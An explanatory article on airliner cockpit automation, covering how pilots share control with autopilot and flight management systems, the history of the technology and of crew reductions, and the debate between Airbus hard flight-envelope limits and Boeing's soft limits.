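# Cockpit automation and the changing authority of airline pilots

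## How pilots and automatic systems share the flying of an airliner

Cockpit automation consists of systems that steer an airliner, set its engine power, calculate its path and monitor its equipment without continuous input from the pilots. A modern airliner normally has two pilots, who fly by hand around take-off and landing. In between, they mostly give instructions to the automatic systems and check the results. This arrangement took about a century to develop.

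Automation has made flying safer, as the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) acknowledges. But the same audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also reports that pilots who usually fly with automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they have to go back to flying by hand. Since 2013 the FAA has encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, against the trend of the preceding decades. Judging how much authority pilots had lost by then, and how much of it they got back, requires knowing who does what on an ordinary flight.

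### Four systems and a control loop

The autopilot moves the flight controls to reach or hold a commanded attitude, heading, altitude or path. The flight director is a cue on the pilot's main display, usually a pair of bars, that shows the control inputs needed to follow the commanded path. The pilot can follow this guidance by hand or let the autopilot follow it. The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) sets engine power to hold a speed or a thrust level. The flight management system (FMS) is a computer that stores the route, calculates the lateral and vertical path, and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

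The autopilot and autothrottle work as control loops. A sensor measures a quantity, a computer compares the measurement with a target, and the system makes a correction based on the difference. If the target altitude is 35,000 feet and the aircraft is at 34,900, the autopilot moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to raise the nose. As the 100-foot error shrinks, the autopilot reduces the rate of climb. It also allows for how fast the aircraft is already climbing, since otherwise the aircraft would overshoot 35,000 feet and then oscillate around it. The cycle repeats many times a second. A pilot flying by hand does much the same, but less precisely and with more effort.

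Nothing in this loop tests whether 35,000 feet is the right altitude. If a pilot dials in the wrong number, the autopilot will fly to the wrong number very accurately. So it matters where in the process a human acts, and there are three places:

- The pilot can move the controls, and so do the comparing and correcting in person.
- The pilot can set a target, such as a heading or an altitude, on a control panel below the windscreen and leave the correcting to the autopilot.
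- The pilot can program a route into the FMS, which then produces one target after another for the rest of the flight.

Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation*, a 2006 briefing note for crews, calls the second option "selected" guidance and the third "managed" guidance. It treats the panel as the tool for immediate tasks, in which the pilot acts briefly with the head up and the aircraft responds promptly. Programming the FMS takes longer, keeps the pilot's head down, and affects the flight later. An error in setting the panel's heading knob therefore shows up within seconds, whereas a wrong waypoint in the FMS may have no effect for an hour.

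### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

The two pilots divide the work by role. In November 2015 the FAA sent airlines a safety alert, *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, because a review had found that airline manuals did not always define the roles clearly. According to the alert, one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring at every moment of the flight. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and energy. The pilot monitoring keeps track of air traffic control instructions and the state of the aircraft, calls out any deviation from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary.

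The alert counts the pilot flying as flying even when the autopilot is on. A pilot flying who needs to do something distracting should first hand the aircraft to the other pilot, with a spoken offer, a spoken acceptance and a short briefing on what the aircraft is doing. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular, states more bluntly in a footnote that the pilot flying is always controlling the airplane, whether the automatic systems are on or off. On this view the autopilot is a tool of the pilot flying, and the job of pilot flying cannot pass to it.

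The second role was formerly called "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), a circular on standard procedures, dropped that term, saying it "misses the point". Crew studies, accident data and pilots' own experience had shown that monitoring was this pilot's main contribution. Neither role depends on rank. Captains and first officers commonly take turns as pilot flying, and the captain remains in command throughout.

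### One flight from take-off to landing

On a two-hour flight in a twin-engined jet with all four systems, the first officer might be the pilot flying. Before departure, the pilots load the route into the FMS by typing it or accepting an upload, then check it.

The first officer flies the take-off by hand. The autothrottle holds take-off thrust, the flight director shows how far to raise the nose, and the captain watches the engine instruments and calls out the speeds. Some smaller jets, such as the CRJ-200, often have no autothrottle, so a pilot sets the thrust as well. US rules forbid using the autopilot below 500 feet in the initial climb, unless the aircraft's manual specifies a lower height and the FAA approves it. Above that height, the first officer can switch it on. Airbus advises pilots to centre the flight director bars by hand first. If the bars still show a large correction when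 the autopilot comes on, it may overshoot its target or startle the crew with a large change of pitch or bank.

During the climb, the autothrottle holds a fixed thrust and the autopilot controls speed with the elevators, lowering the nose if the aircraft is too slow and raising it if it is too fast. When the aircraft levels off, the autopilot uses the elevators to hold altitude, and the autothrottle varies the thrust to hold speed. Airbus summarises the principle in a briefing note as constant thrust (or idle) for take-off, climb and descent, and constant speed for cruise and approach. Each of these settings is called a mode, and it determines which variable a system controls and the target for that variable. A strip at the top of the main display shows the current modes, and the crew have to read it to know which system is controlling the speed.

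Pilots do the least manual flying during cruise. The flight management system supplies the route, the autopilot follows it, and the autothrottle maintains the speed. The pilots talk to controllers, check fuel and weather, and compare the aircraft's progress with the plan. Above 29,000 feet, controllers may separate aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet, down from an earlier minimum of 2,000. Airlines require the autopilot to hold altitude that closely, so hand-flying is hardly an option.

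Before the descent, the crew prepare the FMS for the arrival. The autothrottle then brings the engines back towards idle, and the autopilot either follows the calculated profile or holds a speed. Near the airport, controllers often give headings and altitudes that depart from the programmed route. The first officer then stops relying on the FMS and sets each new heading and altitude on the panel, which is simpler and gives the crew more time. If a controller changes the runway at the last minute, Airbus advises against reprogramming the FMS unless the crew have already prepared the alternative. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, explains that trying to keep up with rapid changes through the FMS can overload both pilots until they lose track of where the aircraft is.

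On the final approach the autopilot typically picks up the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the correct angle of descent. It has to do so within the standard capture zone, which reaches 10 nautical miles from the runway and 8 degrees either side of the centreline. The crew check the capture against other instruments because false signals exist. In 2012 an Airbus A340 approaching Paris captured a false signal, and according to SKYbrary the confused crew came close to losing control. While the aircraft descends, the pilots set the panel to the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing.

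The first officer usually disconnects the autopilot in the last few minutes and lands by hand. Suitably equipped aircraft can also land automatically, mostly in poor visibility, and in 1997 the FAA already counted automatic landing among the features that airline crews routinely used. If the crew abandon the approach, Airbus recommends using the autopilot and autothrust for the climb away, to reduce workload. In a 2006 note, it generally favours using both systems throughout the flight. Under a separate policy, Airbus asks that pilots regularly get to fly by hand on passenger flights, so its overall advice favours automation less strongly than the older note suggests.

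### Four levels of automation use

The Office of Inspector General sorted these ways of flying into four levels, on the basis of data from airlines and manufacturers.

| Level | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilots do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Program the flight in advance; the systems control the aircraft from that information |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Direct changes of heading, speed and altitude on a control panel |
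| Manual | Off | On | Fly by hand with guidance from the flight director, mainly at take-off, initial departure and landing |
| All automation off, or full manual | Off | Off | Fly by hand without the flight director, for instance to avoid a collision or recover from a stall |

The first two levels have the same systems switched on and differ in whether the targets come from the FMS or the panel. The third level counts as "manual" although a machine still sets the thrust and a computer still shows the pilot where to point the nose. The flight just described never reached the fourth level. The audit associates that level with emergencies, so a pilot could fly for a long time without needing it and then need it without warning.

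The scheme is useful, but it is simpler than a real cockpit. The FAA's 2022 circular lists combinations missing from the table, such as autopilot on with autothrottle off, or autothrottle on with both autopilot and flight director off. Crews can also let the FMS steer left and right while they set the altitude on the panel themselves. The circular acknowledges that referring to levels may help communication, but it calls them "simple hierarchies" of certain combinations and says pilots should be proficient in all the combinations and able to choose among them.

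According to the audit, airliners fly automatically for 90 percent of flight time. That would leave twelve minutes of manual flying on a two-hour flight, which fits the description above. The figure is often repeated, but it is an estimate by senior FAA officials, who told the auditors that no industry-wide analysis existed to validate it. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited analysed data to find out how much their pilots used the autopilot. It is also unclear how the estimate treats a departure that a pilot flies by hand with the autothrottle on. The FAA's later circular gives no percentage, but it reports that operational data show pilots flying manually for only a small portion of total flight time, usually just take-off and landing. This general finding seems safe to rely on, unlike the exact figure.

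### The captain's authority

None of this has reduced the captain's legal authority. The central provision in US law is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, June 2026 wording). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may deviate from any rule in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, and must send the FAA a written report if it requests one. For domestic airline flights, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the captain command over the rest of the crew "without limitation".

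The international rule is similar. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets it out in *Rules of the Air* (2024), the current edition of Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. Annex 2 gives the pilot in command final authority over the "disposition of the aircraft while in command". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) made the same sentence binding European law. Annex 2 also makes captains responsible for complying with the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not". That wording plainly covers a captain whose first officer is flying and, read naturally, one whose autopilot is flying. Neither section 91.3 nor these clauses of Annex 2 makes an exception for automatic flight. Under Annex 2, the captain also remains responsible for taking whatever action will best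 avert a collision, including manoeuvres advised by an automatic collision-avoidance system.

A pilot's legal authority does not guarantee the practical ability to override a system. That ability depends partly on equipment, and the FAA requires controls that disengage the autopilot quickly. Airbus tells pilots to press the disconnect button before flying manually, and never to override the autopilot or autothrust by force. The ability to override also depends on time, skill, and noticing that something is wrong, none of which a regulation can supply. Some equipment acts against the pilot's inputs by design. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from the Australian regulator, describes the stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward if the pilot does not respond as the aircraft nears a stall, and other systems that limit how hard a pilot can manoeuvre. Such limits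 do not change the captain's final authority under section 91.3.

Because the law puts the captain in charge, accident investigators look at the captain early. *Pilot In Command* (Reigel, 2005), an aviation lawyer's commentary, lists the captain's actions among the primary subjects of any accident investigation. But investigators may also find causes beyond the captain's actions. In November 1979 an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing flight to Antarctica hit the slopes of Mount Erebus, and the first investigation blamed pilot error. According to CASA, a Royal Commission later found that part of the cause was a correction to the flight plan's coordinates that nobody had told the crew about. The corrected route led to the mountain, but the crew believed it ran down McMurdo Sound, so the captain had no reason to use his full legal authority to turn away.

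## How automation grew from wing levelling to whole-flight management

The autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system reached airliners separately, over about seventy years. Each took over work that exhausted pilots, that they could not do in fog, or that cost airlines money in fuel and salaries. Crews also shrank, and the removal of the flight engineer caused a dispute that reached the White House.

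### Holding the aircraft steady

Early aeroplanes did not stay level by themselves, so when a gust tipped a wing, the pilot had to correct the bank before it steepened. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA review of cockpit design, traces the first patent for a stabilising device to Hiram Maxim in 1891, twelve years before the first powered flight. Orville Wright won the 1913 Collier Trophy, an American aviation prize, for flying hands-off with an automatic stabiliser.

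The Sperry company's stabiliser used gyroscopes, fast-spinning wheels whose axes keep pointing in one direction while the aircraft tilts around them. It used this fixed direction to measure how far the aircraft had tipped, then moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was level again. In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry, the founder's son, flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked along a wing. The stabiliser kept the aeroplane upright, but Sperry still had to steer, manage the engine and land.

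By the 1930s autopilots controlled pitch, roll and yaw together, mainly to relieve pilot fatigue. In July 1933 Wiley Post flew around the world alone, helped by a gyroscopic autopilot, a variable-pitch propeller and a radio compass. The *New York Times*, which Billings quotes, predicted that commercial flying would become automatic. On long airline flights the autopilot held a heading and an attitude for hours. The heading gyroscope drifted, so the pilot periodically reset it against the magnetic compass. The pilot also still handled navigation, engine power, take-off and landing.

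In September 1947 a US Air Force C-54, the military version of the DC-4 airliner, flew from Newfoundland to England with automatic systems controlling the take-off, cruise and landing. The flight was a demonstration, and nearly two decades passed before airlines landed automatically with passengers aboard. A crew that can correct an autopilot fault at 10,000 feet may have no time to do so at 50 feet.

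### Landing in fog

An autopilot that could fly across an ocean was little help in landing when the pilot could not see the runway. In 1930 the engineer F. W. Meredith told the Royal Aeronautical Society that air transport in fog was already practicable "but it involves an element of risk". The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* quoted this remark in 1963 and urged airlines to accept the remaining risk, because new British airliners such as the VC10 and the Trident already carried automatic landing equipment.

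The equipment came largely from the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government research group. The unit expected the instrument landing system, which used two radio beams, to make bad-weather flying considerably easier over the next few years, so it put automatic landing ahead of further improvements to approach aids (Taylor, 1945, *Automatic Blind Landing*). The beams could guide an aircraft close to the runway but were not accurate enough for touchdown. The unit therefore used a magnetic cable laid on the ground for more precise steering and a radio altimeter, which measured height by bouncing a signal off the surface (Charnley, *Blind Landing*).

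*Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* describes how the unit extended a standard autopilot to land the aircraft. The autopilot followed the descent beam to between 100 and 150 feet, then held a constant attitude until about 50 feet. From there the radio altimeter controlled the flare, in which the nose is raised to slow the descent before touchdown. The rate of descent fell roughly in proportion to height, so an aircraft descending at 10 feet per second at 50 feet would descend at about 5 feet per second at 25 feet.

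The system also needed an autothrottle, especially in jets. Billings notes that jets were faster and less aerodynamically stable than the propeller airliners they replaced, and required very precise control on approach. At low speeds a jet's drag increases as it slows down, so a small loss of speed leads to a larger one unless someone adds thrust. Pilots had been making these corrections by hand throughout the approach. With an autothrottle, the pilot chose the speed and checked that it held that speed.

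The Trident made the first automatic landing by an airliner in scheduled passenger service on 10 June 1965, according to the FAST Museum, a British aviation museum. The first truly blind one followed on 4 November 1966.

A single autopilot was not reliable enough to land passengers in fog. Suppose an autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours and any failure in the last 30 seconds of a landing is fatal. The risk would be about one in 120,000 per landing, or about eight aircraft lost in every million landings. With a second autopilot, a disagreement between the two reveals a fault but not which one has it, so both have to disconnect and the pilot has to take over in fog.

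The Trident had three channels. If one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it and the remaining pair completed the landing. Engineers call such a system fail-operational. On the same assumptions, the chance that two of the three fail in the last 30 seconds is about one in five billion. This figure is valid only if the channels fail independently, and a shared power supply or design error would invalidate it. Brown and Gurney, in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, record that international opinion long held that a fail-operational system was necessary when pilots could see less than 400 metres along the runway. The pilots decided whether to begin the approach, watched the instruments, and abandoned the landing if the system failed before the final stage.

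### Navigation without a navigator

Over an ocean, out of range of most radio beacons, a navigator worked out the aircraft's position from the stars, long-range radio signals, and speed, heading and elapsed time. Inertial navigation determined position without any outside reference. Accelerometers measure the aircraft's acceleration, and gyroscopes track which way the accelerometers point. A computer adds up the accelerations over time to get velocity, and the velocities to get distance. For example, an aircraft that starts from rest and accelerates at one metre per second squared for 100 seconds reaches 100 metres per second and travels five kilometres.

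Inertial navigation calculates each position from the one before, so the pilots had to enter the starting coordinates correctly, and small sensor errors added up to about a mile for each hour of flight. The Boeing 747 carried inertial navigation as standard when it entered service in 1970. The pilots entered a series of waypoints, the autopilot steered towards each in turn, and the crew compared the positions from the separate inertial units. Airlines no longer needed a specialist navigator.

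### Joining the devices together

In the 1970s, pilots still transferred information between most of these devices by hand. They read the aircraft's position from one instrument and set a heading on another. They looked up economical speeds in tables and worked out in their heads when to descend. As fuel prices rose, imprecision became expensive, because an aircraft that descends too early burns extra fuel flying level in the thicker air lower down.

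The FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 in 1980. According to McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, its single digital guidance system replaced the separate autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and speed command of the earlier DC-9-50. Either of its two computers could run the whole system. The new autothrottle worked throughout the flight, whereas the older one worked only on approach.

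The Boeing 767, which entered airline service in September 1982, went further with a flight management system (FMS). The FMS stored one database of waypoints, routes and procedures and another of the aircraft's drag, engine thrust and fuel consumption. The pilots entered the day's route, weight, cruising altitude and forecast winds. During the flight, the FMS also received the aircraft's position from the inertial units and radio beacons, and its speed and altitude from the air data sensors. It used all this to calculate a lateral path, a speed and a vertical path.

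For the lateral path, the computer measures how far the aircraft is from the line between two waypoints and the angle at which it is approaching or leaving that line. In simplified form:

bank target = (a × distance off the line) + (b × angle off the line)

The constants a and b set how strongly the aircraft responds. If an aircraft is flying parallel to its route but half a mile to the right, the target is a left bank. As the aircraft turns towards the line, the angle term reduces the bank, so it joins the route without swinging across it.

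Speed is a matter of cost. Flying faster burns more fuel per mile but saves time, for which the airline pays in crew wages and maintenance. The computer looks for the speed that makes this quantity as small as possible:

cost per mile = (fuel price × fuel burned per hour + other costs per hour) ÷ ground speed

The cheapest speed depends on hourly costs and fuel price only through their ratio, so the crew enter that ratio as a single number, the cost index. At zero, the flight management computer ignores hourly costs and selects the speed that goes furthest on the fuel. A higher index produces a faster flight.

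The flight management computer plans the descent backwards from the point where the aircraft must reach a given altitude. An aircraft cruising at 35,000 feet that must cross a waypoint at 10,000 has to lose 25,000 feet. A jet with its engines idling covers roughly three miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so a pilot doing the sum by hand would start down about 75 miles before the waypoint. The computer adjusts this estimate for weight, wind and the distance needed to slow down.

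The FMS then passes these targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. The 767 also had an electronic map that showed the route and the aircraft's position on it. Pilots of older aircraft had to picture this from a needle showing bearing and a counter showing distance.

Pilots now had to enter and check the data, choose the modes, and revise the plan whenever air traffic control changed it. One airline pilot, writing in Flying magazine, recalled moving from the Boeing 727 to the 767. The 727's autopilot had a knob that he turned to change direction and pushed to descend, and the aircraft normally had no autothrottle, which he thought had "kept us in the automation loop". On the 767, the vertical navigation function often reached a programmed altitude too late or exceeded the selected speed, which puzzled crews. Later software improved the function.

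That is one pilot's memory, but a working group of pilots and specialists described a related problem in the Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators' *The Future Flight Deck* (1995). They wrote that the cruise had become monotonous and highly automated, while reprogramming the FMS after a change of route took a great deal of work. Automation therefore saved work mostly when the pilots were already least busy. Fly-by-wire, which the Airbus A320 brought to airliners in 1988, changed the connection between the pilot's controls and the aircraft's control surfaces.

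### From five crew members to three

Early airliners had five people on the flight deck on long ocean routes, but fewer on most domestic ones. Amanda Simpson, a former Airbus research executive, gives the figure of five for early airliners in general in an opinion article for Aerospace America. In 1931, US rules required a copilot only on aircraft that carried at least 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds, according to the crew chronology compiled by McLucas and colleagues. Most American airliners of the time flew with one pilot.

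On long routes, the radio operator left the cockpit first, once better radios let pilots talk to the ground themselves. The navigator followed as Doppler radar, long-range radio navigation and inertial systems spread. The flight engineer's removal caused more conflict than either of these changes.

Pan American put flight engineers on its ocean-going flying boats in 1935. They repaired the aircraft in flight and at remote stops, controlled engine power and monitored fuel. By 1947 US airlines were arguing that domestic flights did not need flight engineers. The pilots' and engineers' unions replied that heavier traffic, constant radio work and complex four-engined aircraft were exhausting two-person crews. The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US regulator, sided with the unions in 1948 and required an engineer on any transport with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The first American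 jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, therefore had three-person cockpit crews.

In April 1965 the FAA stopped using weight, a crude measure of workload, to set crew size for new designs and began assessing workload itself. It soon certified the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. Having lost the general rule, the unions pressed individual airlines to keep a third crew member. United's pilots won one on the 737 through arbitration, and several smaller airlines followed. Wien, an Alaskan carrier, decided in 1977 to drop the third crew member, and its pilots struck until a presidential board persuaded both sides to accept two-person crews in 1979. By then only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. *The third man* (Komons, 1987), a history published by the FAA, dates the controversy from 1947 to 1981.

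### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80 for two pilots. This reopened the argument, because Boeing was planning two-pilot cockpits for its larger 757 and 767. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, threatened to strike on 2 March 1981. An agreement with the government averted the strike and led to the task force, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that July.

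President Reagan appointed three members on 5 March: John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. He gave them 120 days to determine whether two-person crews could fly the new generation of jets safely, and whether certifying those jets for two pilots was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote safety. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights, and commissioned their own analysis of accidents.

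The analysis covered 230 accidents to US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
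| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews appear better in the first three rows, and three-person crews in the last. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on the 747 explained most of it. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count by departures, because most accidents happen near airports and a long cruise adds hours without adding much risk. They concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable, and inferred from this that aircraft with two-person crews were "at least as safe".

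That last step goes beyond the evidence. Finding no difference among 74 accidents does not show that none exists. The comparison also mixed crew size with type of aircraft, since the two-person group consisted of short-haul twinjets and the other group included every large long-haul jet. The record came from older designs without flight management systems. It does show that two pilots could fly a small jet without an obvious loss of safety, since two-pilot crews had by then made more than 19 million departures.

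The unions had some contrary evidence. ALPA analysed confidential reports that pilots and controllers had sent to NASA, and found that two-person crews more often reported straying from their assigned altitude. The task force repeated the analysis and got a similar result. It also found that, in near-collisions where a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time to evade it, the third crew member had seen it first in 37 percent of cases, slightly more than an equal share, despite having the worst view. But one of the pilots might have seen it a moment later. The task force declined to rely on these reports because they were voluntary and unverified, and because analysts often had to guess the crew size.

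ALPA and the Flight Engineers' International Association also objected to how the manufacturer, Douglas, had measured workload. Douglas had used time-line analysis, which adds up the time each visible action takes and compares the total with the time available. If a crew has 20 seconds to do 12 seconds of work, the workload is 60 percent. Douglas conceded that this method did not count thinking, watching or deciding. ALPA pointed out that pilots had made numerous errors in the test flights that imitated airline operations, even though their measured workload never became high. The union wanted realistic simulator trials with airline pilots, but the FAA said it lacked the facilities to run them.

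McLucas and colleagues accepted parts of this criticism but did not think it changed the answer. They found that Douglas had used the best methods generally accepted at the time, and that no practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size from differences in training, procedures and personality. They also gave less weight than the unions to the risk that a pilot would fall ill. US airlines had recorded 84 cases of incapacitation in flight since 1962, and none had led to a known fatal accident.

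On 2 July 1981 the task force unanimously found that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and that the FAA had certified it properly. It found that two could "potentially" fly the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 safely as well, subject to each aircraft's certification tests. It concluded that safety would not justify a third crew member in any of these aircraft, and that if crews were overloaded or distracted, airlines should remove the distractions.

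The task force held that automation on the DC-9-80 had changed the number of pilots' tasks but not their nature, and that existing workload tests were therefore still adequate. It accepted that some tasks on the 757 and 767, and the kinds of errors pilots made, might differ from those on earlier aircraft. It also agreed with ALPA that cockpit technology would probably change the pilot's role significantly over the next 20 years, and it recommended research into the effects of automation on crews. But it saw no reason to delay certification until that research was complete.

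Boeing had to rework the 767s it had already begun building with a third seat. Hamilton (2026), writing for the aviation site Leeham News, cites labour savings as a major reason Boeing and its customers wanted two-person crews. A common pilot qualification for the 757 and 767 would also simplify training and scheduling. McLucas and colleagues had refused to attribute either side's position to money or jobs alone, arguing that an unsafe cockpit would ruin an airline and an unnecessary salary could put its crews out of work.

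Automatic controls took over much of the engineer's routine work on fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems, and a central screen alerted the pilots when something needed attention. Boeing argued that this equipment monitored the aircraft more reliably than a third person could. ALPA objected that the remaining duties would fall to the two pilots, who would no longer have all the system information always in view.

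Two pilots are now the international minimum for large passenger aircraft, according to *Single-pilot airline operations*. In *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels*, the pilots' union ALPA defends that minimum against proposals for a single pilot, citing workload and incapacitation among its reasons. The union had earlier defended keeping a third crew member in the cockpit.

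## Systems that can limit or overrule the pilot

When a Boeing 727 pilot pulled back the control column, cables and hydraulic actuators moved the elevators by a corresponding amount. The hydraulics supplied most of the force, but no system checked whether the movement was safe, so a hard enough pull could stall the aircraft or damage its structure.

Fly-by-wire puts computers between the pilot's controls and the actuators that move the control surfaces. The controls produce an electrical signal, which the computers combine with measurements of speed, attitude and acceleration before they command the actuators. The computers can therefore carry out the pilot's input fully, partly or not at all.

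On the Airbus A320, the pilot pushes or pulls the sidestick to request a load factor, which is lift divided by weight, measured in g. Level flight takes 1 g. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the computers hold 1 g and trim the aircraft to keep its path steady. The pilot moves the stick sideways to request a rate of roll. The same stick movement produces much the same response at 150 knots as at 300, although the elevators must move much further at the lower speed. Billings noted as a drawback that pilots could no longer feel, from pressure on the control column, that the aircraft was going out of trim.

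### The A320's normal law

The rules by which the computers turn requests into movements of the control surfaces are called a control law. When everything works, the A320 flies in normal law, which contains these limits:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to 2.5 g with the flaps and slats retracted; 0 g to 2 g with them extended |
| Bank | 67 degrees; the aircraft rolls back to 33 if the pilot releases the stick |
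| Pitch | 30 degrees nose-up, less at low speed; 15 degrees nose-down |
| Angle of attack | A maximum slightly below the stalling angle |
| Speed | Above the maximum operating speed, the computers raise the nose |

The limit on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, contributes the most to safety. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical point, beyond which the airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft stalls. As the A320 slows down and the angle passes a set threshold, the position of the stick starts to set the angle of attack instead of the load factor. Pulling the stick fully back then gives the maximum permitted angle, and releasing it returns the aircraft to the threshold. If the angle keeps increasing, the autothrust applies full power by itself.

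The bank limit follows from the load limit. In a turn, the lift tilts with the wings, and only its vertical part holds the aircraft up. To stay level, that part must equal the weight:

lift × cos(bank) = weight, so load factor = 1 ÷ cos(bank)

The 67-degree bank limit is almost exactly the steepest bank at which an airliner can hold a level turn within the 2.5 g load limit. A level turn requires 1.15 g at 30 degrees of bank and 2 g at 60 degrees. At 2.5 g, the cosine of the bank angle is 0.4, so the bank is about 66 degrees. Airliners seldom bank beyond 30 degrees, so most pilots never come near the limit.

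At low speed, the wing stalls before it can produce enough lift to reach the load limit. Maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed can reach at most 1.3², or about 1.7 g. It needs nearly 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g, so removing Airbus's load limit would not help a pilot on a slow approach.

The protections also have gaps. The automatic increase in thrust does not work below 100 feet, because it would interfere with landing. In June 1988 an A320 made a low pass at an air show at Habsheim, near Mulhouse, at about 30 feet with its engines close to idle. It flew into trees at the end of the runway and three people died. The limit on angle of attack could stop the wing from stalling, but the aircraft was too low and slow to clear the trees. Billings cites the flight as a case of pilots operating below the height at which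 a protection cuts out.

### What happens when the data fail

All these limits depend on sensors. If the computers lose too much data, or reject it because the sensors disagree, the A320 switches to alternate law. It keeps the load limit but loses the hard limits on angle of attack, bank and pitch. In some cases the computers still push the nose down gently at low speed, but the pilot can override this. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick and the pilot has to trim by hand. If all the flight control computers fail, the pilots still have the rudder and the stabiliser trim. According to Billings, Airbus meant these only to keep the aircraft under control while the crew got the computers working again.

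In alternate law, pilots lose stall protection when their instruments may also be wrong, and they have to know they have lost it. Air France 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, was in alternate law. African Pilot (2026) lists degraded control laws among the situations in which crews lose control, alongside stalls and inappropriate control inputs.

### Boeing's soft limits

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with limits that pilots can override. It has conventional control columns, and its computers make them harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank as steeply as they like. The column also becomes heavier near the stall and above the maximum speed. Engineers call these soft limits, and the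 A320's hard limits. Pilots can also remove the 777's protections entirely with a cockpit switch that disconnects the flight computers. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 already had a version of soft limits in 1990.

Fighter designers had split in the same way. Billings describes a Flight International editorial that contrasted the American F-16, whose computers stop the pilot at the edge of a closely defined flight envelope, with the Soviet MiG-29, which lets the pilot go further but handles progressively worse. The chief test pilot of Mikoyan, the MiG's maker, said the softer method let pilots use their "intellect and initiative to their fullest extent", but admitted that an air force might not prefer it.

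Airbus bases its case for hard limits on emergencies that leave a pilot only seconds to act. A pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the wing close to its maximum lift. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull until the stall warning sounds and then stay near that point by feel. Many pilots would pull too little, or pull too much and stall. Hard limits also protect against ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than emergencies in which a pilot needs 3 g.

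But the designers chose the limit years earlier, for situations they could foresee. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times its limit load without breaking, which for a 2.5 g limit means 3.75 g. A pilot about to hit another aircraft at high speed might accept bent wings to miss it, but the A320's limit prevents the pilot from pulling that hard. Billings concluded that hard limits put the designers, rather than the pilots, in "the position of ultimate command". The objection is even stronger if the data are false, because the pilot then cannot override a limit that the aircraft has not reached.

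Boeing's view is that the person responsible for the aircraft should be able to use all of its capability. The control column becomes harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit, to warn the pilot, who can still decide to pass it. This kind of soft limit may not stop a pilot who has misread the situation and is pulling with both hands. Even a pilot with a good reason to pass the limit cannot know precisely how much margin is left.

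Billings acknowledged that emergencies in which a pilot needs to exceed the limits are so rare that it is difficult to find evidence for either hard limits or limits that pilots can override. The case for hard limits looks stronger for ordinary loss of control, since pilots benefit from the extra freedom only if they face one of these rare emergencies and have the skill to handle it. However, hard limits depend on accurate sensor data.

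### Billings's principles

In the same 1991 review, Billings proposed a set of principles for what he called human-centred automation, meaning automation designed to work cooperatively with the people who operate it. They start from the assumption that the pilot remains responsible for the safety of the flight, and most of them follow from it:

- The human operator must be in command.
- To command effectively, the operator must be involved.
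- To be involved, the operator must be informed.
- The operator must be able to monitor the automatic systems.
- Automatic systems must therefore be predictable.
- They must also be able to monitor the operator.
- Each element of the system must know what the others intend.

The reasoning is that pilots are legally responsible for the flight, so they need to be able to take over when a system fails. They can only do that if they have been following the system and know how it normally behaves. Billings added more specific guidelines that control automation should never fail silently or become "insubordinate", and that designers should not prevent pilots from exceeding normal operating limits without "truly compelling reasons".

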